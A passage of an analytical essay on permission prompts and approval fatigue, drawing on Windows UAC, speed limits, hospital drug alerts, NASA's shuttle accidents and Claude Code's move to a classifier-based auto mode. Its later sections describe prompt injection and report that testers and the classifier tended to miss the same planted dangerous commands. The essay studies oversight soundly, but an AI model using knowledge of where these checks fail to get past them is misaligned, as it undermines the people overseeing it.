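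The approval rate rose even though prompts had become less common. The share of sessions (from logging on to logging off, up to a day) with at least one prompt fell from 50% for early Vista users to 33% with Service Pack 1. We can't tell from these figures whether people became more or less attentive. More careful users might have refused more prompts, but the approval rate rose by only two percentage points, and the mix of prompts had changed too.

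Much of the early reduction in prompts came from changes to programs, without any loosening of the rules. Many programs had asked for administrator rights only because their developers assumed they would have them. The prompts annoyed customers, so the developers rewrote the programs. The number of different programs and tasks that caused prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149 by August 2008. Users lost no protection, because the rewritten programs could no longer change the system without asking.

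Windows itself caused about 40% of all prompts. Its components accounted for 17 of the 50 most frequent prompts in Vista and 29 of the 50 in Service Pack 1, as other companies fixed their programs faster. One user complained to Microsoft about being asked to confirm something they had just told the computer to do. Fathi promised fewer prompts from Windows and clearer wording. In tests of the new designs, 83% of participants could say why they were seeing the prompt. However, Chrome's later experience with certificate warnings suggests that understanding a warning better may hardly change what people do.

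Microsoft also changed the default for Windows 7. Vista users could either be notified of everything or turn UAC off, and the option to turn it off was hard to find. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* described four settings for Windows 7, with the default notifying users only when programs tried to make changes. Windows no longer asked when people changed Windows settings themselves, but it still asked before they installed new software. Microsoft said a broad range of customers wanted this balance, and that fewer prompts would help them concentrate on the important ones.

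#### The test behind the new default

Microsoft had better evidence for this decision than the approval rate. Jon DeVaan explained in *Update on UAC* (February 2009) that the company had followed two groups of ordinary users on an early version of Windows 7. Half had the new setting and half were notified of every change, as in Vista. People found prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session. They saw that many in one session in 24 under the new setting and one in 6.7 under the old one.

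DeVaan also compared how often Windows Defender, Microsoft's anti-malware program, had to clean the machines in each group, and found no meaningful difference. Unlike an approval rate, this comparison measured harm. A plausible explanation is that both groups still saw a prompt before installing software, which is when DeVaan thought UAC helped most. Malicious software that was already running could often avoid triggering a prompt, so the prompts that Microsoft removed may not have been stopping much of it.

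But "no meaningful difference" is hard to interpret without the size of the groups or the number of infections, and DeVaan gave neither. If 1% of the machines had picked up malware during the test, Microsoft would have needed about 2,300 machines in each group to have a good chance of detecting that the looser setting doubled the rate. The test also wouldn't have counted infections that Defender missed.

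A test on an early version also can't show how attackers will respond to the finished product. They have little reason to write malware for a setting that only a few testers have, but much more once it is the default on hundreds of millions of computers. By removing prompts, Microsoft could therefore have increased the danger those prompts guarded against, and a comparison made before the release would not have shown this, however many machines it included.

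#### The dispute of 2009

Before Windows 7 was finished, the bloggers Rafael Rivera and Long Zheng showed that software could abuse the trust the new default placed in Microsoft's own programs, according to Prince (2009) in *Microsoft Agrees to Additional Windows 7 UAC Change to Address Concerns*. Such software could even change the UAC setting without the user's knowledge.

DeVaan defended the default by arguing that the malicious software would already have to be running on the computer, and that nobody had shown a way to get it there without the user's consent. He also said that UAC was not a *security boundary*. When a company calls a barrier a security boundary, it commits to treating any way through it as a security flaw. In his view, UAC was useful for informing people and pushing developers to write better software, but Microsoft had never promised that it would stop an attacker.

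Many of the readers who replied accepted the new default and asked for only one more prompt, for changes to the UAC setting itself. That setting is rarely changed, so the extra prompt would hardly affect how many prompts people saw in a session. One reader compared this to having a house guest, who can take a drink from the fridge without asking but shouldn't be able to remove the lock from the bedroom door. Another disagreed, pointing out that people routinely give installers administrator rights, so a malicious installer wouldn't need to turn UAC off.

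Microsoft gave way almost immediately. Its *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* acknowledged that some readers thought the company had got both the feature and the discussion of it wrong. *Windows 7 Latest News on UAC Changes* listed two corrections for the next test version. The UAC control panel would run with stronger protection, and any change to the UAC level would require confirmation. Microsoft kept the rest of the looser default.

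The case for the prompt that Microsoft added was that a single wrong change to the security setting would turn off every later prompt. Nothing in the approval figures suggested that the added prompt was needed. Users would probably have approved it nearly every time, since most people who change a security setting mean to.

#### Administrator protection

Microsoft has since built a stricter alternative called Administrator protection. Microsoft's *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025) explains that Windows lets some of its own processes gain administrator rights without a prompt, and that malware can exploit this. The new feature removes all these automatic approvals, so a user has to authorise every administrative task, normally with a face, fingerprint or PIN. Windows then runs the task under a separate hidden account and discards the administrator rights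 when the task finishes. Microsoft warned that users might see more prompts, and said it aimed to turn the feature on by default "very soon".

That hasn't happened. Microsoft disclosed Administrator protection in an October 2025 update but then disabled it because of a reliability problem. Microsoft brought it back for testers in March 2026 (*Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7965 Dev Channel*, 2026). It began to reach ordinary Windows 11 machines with an August 2026 update (*August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview*, 2026), and it is off by default. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026) lists the Home, Pro, Enterprise and Education editions as supported, but not yet Windows Server or Microsoft's cloud PCs.

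Microsoft has also lowered its claims for the feature. In an earlier post, it called the feature a new security boundary and promised to fix any reported security bugs in it. The August release note says the feature is not classified as a formal security boundary, though it makes some attacks harder.

Microsoft loosened the UAC default substantially in 2009 and then largely left it alone, so Windows doesn't fit the worst case of the loop model, in which each review loosens the default further until nothing causes a prompt. It does resemble a ratchet in that loosening was faster than tightening. Microsoft went from publishing Vista's approval figures to shipping a looser default in about a year. Users could still choose Vista's stricter behaviour, but in August 2026, about 17 years later, Administrator protection was still off by default. The case for tightening came from people who studied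 attacks, not from users' approvals or complaints.

### Speed limits

Many American road agencies have set speed limits by measuring how fast people drive. Engineers record the speeds of vehicles that aren't held up by traffic and find the *85th-percentile speed*, which 85% of drivers stay at or below. They set the limit near that figure, usually at a multiple of five miles per hour.

The rule dates from the 1930s and 1940s, when traffic engineers were mainly concerned with rural highways. It assumes that most drivers choose a reasonable speed for the road, so a limit that makes most of them lawbreakers is probably wrong. There was also a statistical argument for 85%. If speeds follow a bell curve, the 85th percentile is about one standard deviation above the average, and beyond that point each increase in the limit covers fewer additional drivers.

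Evidence about crashes came later, in 1964, when David Solomon, a researcher at the federal Bureau of Public Roads, reported that drivers on rural highways were least likely to crash when they travelled slightly faster than average. Drivers much slower or faster than the rest crashed more often. Engineers took this as support for limits that keep traffic moving at similar speeds, but many of the slow vehicles in Solomon's data may have been turning or braking. The rural highways he studied also had fewer pedestrians and cyclists than city streets.

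#### The charge of escalation

The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, criticised the 85th-percentile rule in *Reducing Speeding-Related Crashes Involving Passenger Vehicles* (2017). It attributed 112,580 deaths between 2005 and 2014 to crashes that involved speeding, about 31% of all US traffic deaths. The Board found no strong evidence that the 85th-percentile speed was the safest speed on every type of road. It also warned that when an agency raises a limit to match the 85th-percentile speed, drivers may speed up, which raises that speed and justifies a higher limit at the next review.

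At the time, the federal manual on road signs recommended setting speed limits within 5 mph of the 85th-percentile speed. The Board asked the Federal Highway Administration to remove that recommendation and to require engineers to consider other factors that the manual had left optional, such as crash history and pedestrians.

Under the edition published in December 2023, engineers should not rely on the 85th-percentile speed on urban and suburban main roads without considering other factors, including the road's surroundings, design and crash record. Drivers' speeds remain part of the study. In 2025 the Federal Highway Administration added a handbook on setting speed limits for the engineers who have to weigh these factors.

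#### How strong is the loop?

The best-known evidence against the Board's warning comes from another federal study. In *Effects of Raising and Lowering Speed Limits on Selected Roadway Sections* (1997), Martin Parker compared speeds before and after 22 states changed the limits at 100 sites. Some states lowered limits by up to 20 mph and others raised them by up to 15 mph. To allow for general trends, Parker also measured speeds on similar roads whose limits stayed the same. Speeds changed by less than 1.5 mph whether the limit went up or down.

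When states changed their speed limits, violations changed much more than speeds did. More drivers broke a lowered limit and fewer broke a raised one, though they drove at nearly the same speed as before. An agency that judged its limits by the share of drivers who obeyed them would have counted every increase as a great improvement, and approval rates can mislead in the same way.

Parker's result gives a rough estimate of the feedback gain, the change in drivers' speed for each 1 mph change in the limit. A speed change below 1.5 mph implies a gain below 0.3 if the limit moved by 5 mph, and below 0.1 if it moved by 15 mph. The gain may be closer to 0.3 on faster roads. In a 2006 study for the National Cooperative Highway Research Program, Kara Kockelman and colleagues estimated that raising a limit from 55 to 65 mph increased average speeds by about 3 mph, a gain of about 0.3.

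Suppose a road has a 35 mph limit and an 85th-percentile speed of 43 mph, and at every review the agency sets the limit exactly at the 85th-percentile speed.

| Feedback gain | Speed after the first increase | Where the limit settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.0 mph | 43.0 mph |
| 0.1 | 43.8 mph | 43.9 mph |
| 0.3 | 45.4 mph | 46.4 mph |
| 0.6 | 47.8 mph | 55.0 mph |

With a gain of 0.1 to 0.3, the loop raises the limit about 1 to 3 mph more than drivers' original speeds would have justified. The Board was right that the process can reinforce itself, but on these figures it soon levels off. It would continue indefinitely only if drivers sped up by at least 1 mph for every 1 mph added to the limit, and Parker's and Kockelman's results are all far below that.

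The rounding rule can affect the final limit as much as drivers' behaviour does. With a gain of 0.3, an agency that rounds to the nearest 5 mph raises this limit to 45 mph. Speeds then rise to 46 mph, which still rounds to 45, so the limit stays there. An agency that always rounds up would raise the limit from 45 to 50 mph at the next review and then keep it at 50.

Raising speed limits may increase driving speeds more than Parker's study suggests. States chose which limits to change, and most of the limits he examined were already below the average speed of traffic. Drivers have little reason to speed up when a state raises a limit only to the speed they already drive. Parker's comparison would also miss any effect that spread to other roads. Drivers who get used to 70 mph on one highway may go faster on the next, including on the roads he used for comparison, so raising limits across a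 whole state could have a larger effect than raising one.

A small gain in speed isn't necessarily harmless, either. Charles Farmer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated in 2019 that each 5 mph increase in a state's maximum limit was associated with an 8% rise in the fatality rate on interstates and freeways. In a 2011 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Brian Tefft estimated that a pedestrian struck at 32 mph has an average 25% risk of death, and one struck at 42 mph has a 50% risk. A survey of vehicle speeds doesn't record the pedestrians who bear that risk.

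Speed limits have one important advantage over permission prompts, which is that an agency can still measure how fast people drive after it raises a limit. If drivers slow down, the 85th-percentile rule will support a lower limit. But most of Parker's sites had limits below the average speed, so following the rule would nearly always have raised them.

In California, other rules strengthened that push. Police there generally couldn't use radar to enforce a limit unless a recent survey of drivers' speeds supported it, so a city with fast drivers could either raise the limit or lose much of its ability to enforce it. Assembly Bill 43, a 2021 state law, gave cities more freedom. Among other things, it lets them keep the current limit or restore the previous one, whatever the new survey shows, if an engineer confirms that the road has gained no general traffic lanes.

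### Drug alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug on a hospital's computer system, the software checks it against the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results. If it finds a possible problem, it displays an alert, and the doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. The override rate is a click-through rate, often as high as the approval rate for Vista's prompts. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

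In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (2008), van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues studied whether a hospital could switch off warnings that doctors often override, much as a developer with a high approval rate might ask whether to remove approval prompts. They counted the alerts that doctors at a Dutch hospital had overridden in a month, then interviewed 18 doctors and six pharmacists about switching off the most frequently overridden drug interaction warnings. They concluded that there were few opportunities to do this safely.

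Someone who overrides an alert may still think other people need it. A heart specialist who prescribes the same two drugs together every week knows about the interaction and already monitors the patient's blood. For a junior doctor covering another ward at night, the same alert may be the only reminder. The people interviewed disagreed about particular alerts, so no hospital-wide setting would have suited them all. An override may also mean that the doctor read the alert and decided to order a blood test rather than change the drug. The software records that as a dismissal, even though the alert prompted the test.

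#### Right and wrong overrides

Hospitals can check overrides more easily than most software companies can check approvals, because a pharmacist or doctor can read the patient's record and judge whether the decision was sound. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) collected studies that did this in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. At the top of that second range, the dismissed alerts were needless interruptions, but at the bottom, about seven in ten overrides were mistakes.

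The range reflects differences between hospitals, types of alert and reviewers' standards, so it doesn't by itself prove that override rates are uninformative. A comparison within one health system is more convincing. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, examined 157,483 alerts and had reviewers judge a sample of the overrides. Doctors overrode allergy and kidney-function alerts at almost the same rate.

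| Type of alert | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's allergies | 77.4% | 92% | about 62 |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | about 686 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. A hospital that switched off the type of alert doctors overrode more often would have switched off the kidney alerts, even though those were the ones doctors most often ignored when they shouldn't have.

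Most doctors were ignoring the kidney alerts, so the hospital needed to find out why instead of leaving the alerts unchanged. Perhaps the alert came too early in prescribing, or didn't say what a safer dose would be. A high override rate was a reason to investigate both types of alert, but the hospital needed to show fewer allergy alerts and make the kidney alerts more effective.

Mistaken overrides harm patients. In a 2018 study of intensive care, Adrian Wong and colleagues found 16.5 actual or potential injuries from drugs for every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 for every 100 appropriate ones. About four in five overrides in the study were appropriate, so a hospital that looked only at the overall quality of its doctors' decisions might have been satisfied.

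#### Removing alerts by risk

Too many alerts can also be dangerous. Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported in 2017 that primary care doctors became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one during the same visit. The study was observational, and some of the decline might be because patients with more reminders tend to have more complicated illnesses. But the finding gives hospitals a reason to remove alerts that do little good.

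Hospitals can keep their drug interaction alerts but vary how much they interrupt doctors. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, compared two hospitals that used the same information about drug interactions. One sorted its alerts into three levels. The most serious blocked the prescription, the middle level required a reason for continuing, and the mildest only displayed information. The other hospital showed all its alerts in the same way. Doctors accepted 29% of the interruptive alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second.

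At the hospital that sorted alerts into levels by seriousness, doctors accepted all of the most serious ones, compared with 34% at the other hospital. This is weak evidence that the levels made doctors pay more attention, because the software at the first hospital didn't let them override those alerts. The middle level is a better test because doctors at both hospitals could override its alerts. They accepted 29% of them at the hospital with levels and 10% at the other. With only two hospitals, some of the gap could still come from differences between their doctors or patients.

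A more recent trial removed some alerts altogether. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2024) studied nine Dutch intensive care units that switched, at randomly assigned times, from the standard set of drug-interaction alerts to a smaller one. Specialists had chosen the smaller set by judging which drug combinations put intensive care patients at high risk. After the switch, patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations.

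This trial is the best evidence in any of the three cases that fewer prompts can make people safer, because the researchers measured what patients were given rather than how doctors responded to the alerts. It also suggests that van der Sijs and colleagues found so few alerts to switch off because they were looking for ones a whole hospital could do without. Intensive care staff monitor patients' hearts and blood continuously, so an interaction that needs a warning on an ordinary ward may not need one there. The trial doesn't support using doctors' overrides to decide which alerts to remove, since the specialists selected the alerts by how dangerous the drug combination was.

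Hospitals have seldom reduced their alerts, even though doctors override them at rates that would have tempted a software company to remove them. If anything, hospitals have added more. The companies that supply drug databases have reason to fear blame for leaving out a warning, and much less reason to fear blame for including one that doctors ignore, so it is easier to add an alert than to remove one. Defaults can therefore become stricter over time as well as looser, depending on which mistakes people can trace back to whoever sets them.

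A hospital can also stop showing doctors an alert but have the software keep recording each time it would have appeared. Pharmacists can then follow those patients' blood tests and diagnoses to see whether more of them come to harm. If they do, the hospital has evidence for restoring the alert.

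## Is this normalization of deviance?

*Normalization of deviance* is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for an organisation's gradual acceptance of departures from its own safety standard. She developed it to explain why NASA kept launching space shuttles with a known flaw, which destroyed Challenger in January 1986. Security specialists now apply the term to AI agents, where the pattern looks similar. A developer relaxes a safeguard, nothing terrible happens, and the developer takes that as a reason to relax it further. People often retell the Challenger story as one of broken rules, which is not what Vaughan found.

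### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Its booster rockets were made of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The first ring held back the hot gas and the second was a backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986 that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

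| Date | What engineers found | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a test, the joint opened under pressure instead of closing | Kept the basic design, with larger rings and thicker shims |
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a ring to a depth of 0.053 inches | Kept flying |
| 1982 | The second ring might not work as a backup | Reclassified the seals, then waived the rule that required a backup |
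| February 1984 | Gas had eroded two rings on one flight | Accepted that some erosion might happen again |
| January 1985 | After a very cold launch, gas had got past a first ring and reached the second | Judged such cold unlikely to recur |
| Mid-1985 | A first ring had failed and gas had eroded the second | Put a constraint on later launches, then waived it each time |

In 1984 NASA relied on a calculation that hot gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal, which left a margin of 0.005 inches. The standard had changed from allowing no contact with hot gas to tolerating some damage.

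Damage also became more common. The Commission's flight records show that hot gas damaged or heated booster seals on two of the first nine flights and 12 of the next 15. One probable cause was a preflight safety check in which technicians pumped air into the joints to test the seals. When NASA raised the air pressure, the test seems to have blown more holes in the putty that protected the seals.

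The night before Challenger's last launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Thiokol's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F.

### People who followed the rules

Vaughan began with the Commission's explanation that managers under pressure to launch had broken NASA's rules. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes finding that the agency's own documents contradicted it. The Commission had understood "waiving" a launch constraint as ignoring it, whereas a waiver at NASA was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra engineering review. The Commission was also shocked to find the words "acceptable risk" in the booster charts, but Vaughan found the same words in charts for other parts of the shuttle.

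Diane Vaughan concluded that conformity caused the Challenger disaster. Each time engineers found O-ring damage, they treated it as a possible danger, analysed it, and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The first decision set a numerical limit, and that limit became a precedent after a successful flight. The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had written many of the earlier analyses.

The order in which the evidence arrived partly explains this. Flights without damage followed flights with damage, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. The worst cases seemed to come from freak conditions, and once damage was frequent, it looked normal. Production pressure also mattered. Budget cuts had pushed NASA to run the shuttle like a business. One manager told Vaughan that the boosters' parachutes had taken up more time than the O-rings, because it was expensive when a booster sank.

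Vaughan calls the last part of her explanation *structural secrecy*, meaning that the way an organisation divides up information can hide how serious a problem is, even when nobody conceals anything. At the lowest level of NASA's pre-launch review, engineers argued for a day over thick packages of charts. At the top level, the analysis filled two pages and took ten minutes. Outside safety inspectors heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already classed it as serious.

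Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who fought hardest against the launch, objected that Vaughan's account leaves too little room for individual choice. He told her, "You make us sound like puppets." The Commission's evidence partly supports him. In 1979, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable" in a memo to their superiors. Vaughan replies that Leon Ray, who was behind the early objections, later helped to improve the joint and came to regard it as an acceptable risk.

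A second accident strengthened her case in 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA had come to accept foam strikes much as it had accepted O-ring damage. It compared the engineers' record of past damage to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to fit each larger departure from the design. Vaughan wrote the chapter with this finding, so it isn't independent confirmation, but she had predicted another accident in her 1996 book on Challenger.

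### Testing the comparison

Vaughan's concept has four parts that we can check separately. The organisation has a safety standard, something departs from it, people take a good outcome as proof that the departure is safe, and the organisation revises the standard to allow it. The developer of a coding agent might stop requiring approval for some commands because users approve nearly all of them and little has gone wrong.

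NASA's design set a clear standard, but the developer may not have had one. A decision that no agent should delete files unless a person had checked the command would count as a standard. But if the developer made the agent ask about everything because it hadn't yet worked out which commands were risky, the strict default was a stopgap, and replacing it isn't deviance. Many of the prompts in Windows Vista had even less to do with risk and appeared only because programs asked for rights they didn't need.

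It is also unclear what counts as the departure. Permission prompts exist to let people approve things, so an approval isn't a departure. The equivalent of an eroded O-ring would be evidence that the safeguard doesn't work as designed, such as Anthropic's finding that testers who had seen 50 or more prompts refused only about 5% of planted dangerous commands. A developer who sees a result like that, leaves the prompts alone and still relies on users to stop bad commands is making NASA's mistake, even though the default is strict. NASA's managers kept treating the second O-ring as a backup after it was no longer classified as a reliable one in their own records.

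The comparison fits best when the developer treats a period without accidents as proof of safety. Before Challenger, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing one. Even if each flight had a 12% chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would happen about one time in 20. A developer can collect much more data, because a popular agent can quickly run 173,000 commands. If serious accidents happened once in 57,600 commands, the break-even rate for a ten-second prompt in the earlier example, a run of 173,000 commands without one would happen only about one time in 20.

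However, those commands are good evidence only if the developer would have noticed an accident and future commands resemble past ones. Challenger's booster joints were 22°F colder than on any earlier flight, so engineers could learn little from the earlier successes about how the seals would behave. A coding agent's conditions change too, for example when users connect it to a new tool or attackers start to target it. The developer may also know less about near misses than NASA did. NASA had a record of them because it recovered most of its boosters and measured the damage to the seals, but a developer can't get such a record from approvals and an absence of complaints.

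The developer revises its standard when it changes the default, but that alone doesn't show it has gone wrong. What it compares the next change with matters more. NASA judged new damage against damage it had already accepted. If a developer compares each new default only with the last one, five changes that each increase the number of dangerous commands let through by 20% will all look modest, though together they raise that number to about two and a half times what it was.

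### Two opposite lessons for AI

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted and endorsed it in a post with the same title. Rehberger argues that companies increasingly let language models take consequential actions even though the models' output is unreliable. It is least reliable under *prompt injection*, when an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies relax and may drop human oversight. In his view, they mistake the absence of a successful attack for strong security.

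Normalization of deviance describes well how people misread good outcomes, but it is less clear that these companies are departing from a standard of their own. Security engineers have long held that software shouldn't act on untrusted text without checking it. A company that never adopted this rule is making a bad decision rather than normalizing a departure from it.

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, used the same concept to argue for less human approval. *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* (Lyons, 2026) reports his claim that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and soon a poor one. He would keep human approval for cases that really need it. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Amazon instead bans some destructive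 actions outright, caps what each agent may do, and generates narrower permissions for each task. Whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for what it does.

Brandwine's main example is a hospital worker who stops responding to alarms after too many false ones. This is closer to habituation than to normalization of deviance, because the hospital hasn't decided that ignoring alarms is acceptable. NASA's engineers, by contrast, studied the damaged rings closely and reached the wrong conclusion. Fewer false alarms may help a tired reviewer, but they wouldn't have helped NASA, which needed someone with the authority and information to insist on the original standard.

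Rehberger worries that companies will remove human review because nothing has gone wrong, while Brandwine worries that they will rely on review that has stopped working. Both can be right about the same product, so we can't use the concept of normalization of deviance to decide whether an agent should keep asking for approval.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike NASA's engineers, who worked from the same design and signed the same documents, a coding agent's users don't belong to one organisation. They never meet, and each has their own idea of what is too risky, so a million approvals don't amount to a group gradually abandoning its standard. The concept applies more naturally to the developer, or to a company whose staff use the agent. If a bank requires someone to review every change to its live database, and its managers come to accept that engineers click through those reviews,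 the bank fits Vaughan's description well.

A developer might also reply that it made its change openly and after testing, as Anthropic did when it compared a classifier with human reviewers before changing Claude Code's default. This differs from unnoticed drift, but it isn't a complete defence, because NASA also ran tests and documented its decisions. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that NASA's engineers understood what was happening to the seals and the foam but never understood why. They also had no data on how cold affected O-ring erosion.

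Tests are more convincing if the developer says beforehand which result would make it keep the old default, and if someone outside the project can check the work. NASA's safety staff couldn't provide that kind of check because, as Vaughan explains in *System Effects*, they had no means of running their own tests and relied on funding from the programme they were supposed to check.

Hindsight makes the concept look more reliable than it is. NASA gave more than 700 shuttle parts the same official rating as the boosters for the harm their failure could cause, and it accepted known flaws in many components. Most of those decisions never led to a disaster, so few people study them. NASA also grounded the shuttle for problems it recognised as deadly, such as a cracked fuel duct. Vaughan has since suggested that the concept could explain how social workers overlook abuse in foster families and how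 sexual content became routine in the media, and she describes the gradual acceptance of anomalies as part of all change. If that is right, a developer getting used to a looser default doesn't show that the default is dangerous.

### Drift without a shared standard

Another theory handles separate users and companies better, because it doesn't require anyone to share a standard or revise one. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as moving within three limits: what the organisation can afford, how much effort people will put up with, and what is safe. Managers push for efficiency and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move work towards the limit of safe operation, which people often can't see until they have crossed it.

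Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and too many passengers had made the ship less stable. The design of the berth and pressure to save time had also changed how the crew docked. Different people made these decisions, each trying to do their own job efficiently, and none of them could see how the risks added up.

He also explains why extra safeguards can weaken. When several protect against the same accident, weakening one has no visible effect, so the people responsible for each can relax without learning that the others have done the same. Suppose a user, an automatic classifier and a company's access controls each independently stop nine in ten dangerous commands, so that one dangerous command in 1,000 gets through. If each safeguard is allowed to weaken because the other two are there, and stops only half,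 one in eight gets through, or 125 times as many. Yet if only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who runs 500 commands a month will wait 16 months, on average, for an accident.

Rasmussen's account fits coding agents well. Users save allow rules to avoid effort, developers remove prompts so that people get more done, and employers give agents wider access for the same reason. A computer simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced the drift he described, which shows that his account is coherent but not how often such drift happens. The pressures don't always loosen safeguards, though, as the growth of hospital drug alerts shows.

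Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins were a lasting solution, because people adapt and use them up. Safety campaigns work only while someone keeps up the pressure. He thought it more promising to make the limit of safe operation visible and let people learn to work near it. On his view, a milder default with clear limits could be safer than a strict one that users gradually find ways around.

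## What have AI agents and chatbots shown so far?

Anthropic changed a strict default in Claude Code that users were already working around. The company has since published usage data and several tests in support of the change, and other researchers have studied how people supervise agents.

### How Claude Code's default changed

Anthropic reported in its early 2026 description of auto mode that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, so the refusal rate had more than halved.

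That could be habituation, but Claude's models also improved over those months, so the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. The people answering prompts also changed. Those most tired of prompts could move to auto mode or turn off the checks, which removed their answers from the count. If they had been the most likely to approve, their departure should have lowered the approval rate, but it rose. Anthropic doesn't say whether it counted the same kinds of prompt both times.

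The 97% also leaves out every command that never caused a prompt. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. About half of active command-line users had created allow rules, and many of these rules were very broad. Anthropic found that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed everything run through an interpreter such as Python, which it considers nearly equivalent, since a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. Even if they are shares of only those with rules, almost a quarter of active users had removed most of the protection the default was supposed to give them.

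From August 14, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode, where a classifier blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. People who had already chosen another mode kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to switch. Auto mode remained optional for Enterprise customers and developers using the Claude API. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new Pro, Max and Team sessions in most Claude apps the following week.

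Claude Code is stricter when nobody is there to answer its approval requests. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions start unattended runs in manual mode if the user hasn't set a mode. Claude Code then refuses any action that needs approval, unless an allow rule or another check set up in advance permits it.

The August change loosened the default for people who had read every prompt, but it gave more protection to anyone who accepted auto mode after running with the checks off. Auto mode also suspends the broadest allow rules, because commands that matched them would never reach the classifier. Narrow rules still apply in auto mode, and the broad ones apply again when the user leaves it. Anthropic therefore did not treat its users' broadest stored approvals as instructions to follow in auto mode.

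### How experienced users supervise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how supervision changes with experience, using data on people who joined Claude Code after September 19, 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users also interrupted the agent more often, from 5% of turns at around ten sessions to about 9% later. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

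Anthropic attributes this to experienced users supervising differently. Beginners check each action beforehand, so they rarely have to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also acknowledges that some people may just have been setting up the product to suit a preference they already had.

The comparison may partly reflect which users stay. Someone who joined in late September and reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. If such heavy users were more willing than others to hand over control from the start, automatic approval would be more common among experienced users even if nobody had changed their habits. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their first session to their 750th.

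Interruptions are also a weaker safeguard than the higher rate might suggest. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude classified, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Interrupting can stop a misguided rewrite halfway through, but it can't recover a database the agent has already deleted. Only 0.8% of the actions Anthropic examined on its public API appeared irreversible, so interrupting is good enough for most of an agent's work, and permission prompts matter most for the few actions that can't be undone.

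Users often disagree with what an agent has done. *SWE-chat*, a 2026 study of real coding sessions, found that people sent a correction after about 46% of their requests, whether they wrote code with the agent or left all of it to the agent. It also found that users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns. With so many corrections, people are probably not approving 97% of commands because they are content with the agent's work. However, a correction usually concerns the quality of the code, and someone can dislike the code while correctly judging the command harmless.

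### The planted command

To measure how often users catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not what behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

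Anthropic also counted the cases where the testers and auto mode disagreed, from which we can work out the rest.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A system that ran a command only if both the tester and auto mode allowed it would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone. Testers would have refused about 17 of the 116 commands auto mode missed if they had caught these at the same rate as the others, but they refused only six. The testers and auto mode apparently tended to miss the same commands, so a company that has people review what auto mode allows shouldn't assume that their failures are independent.

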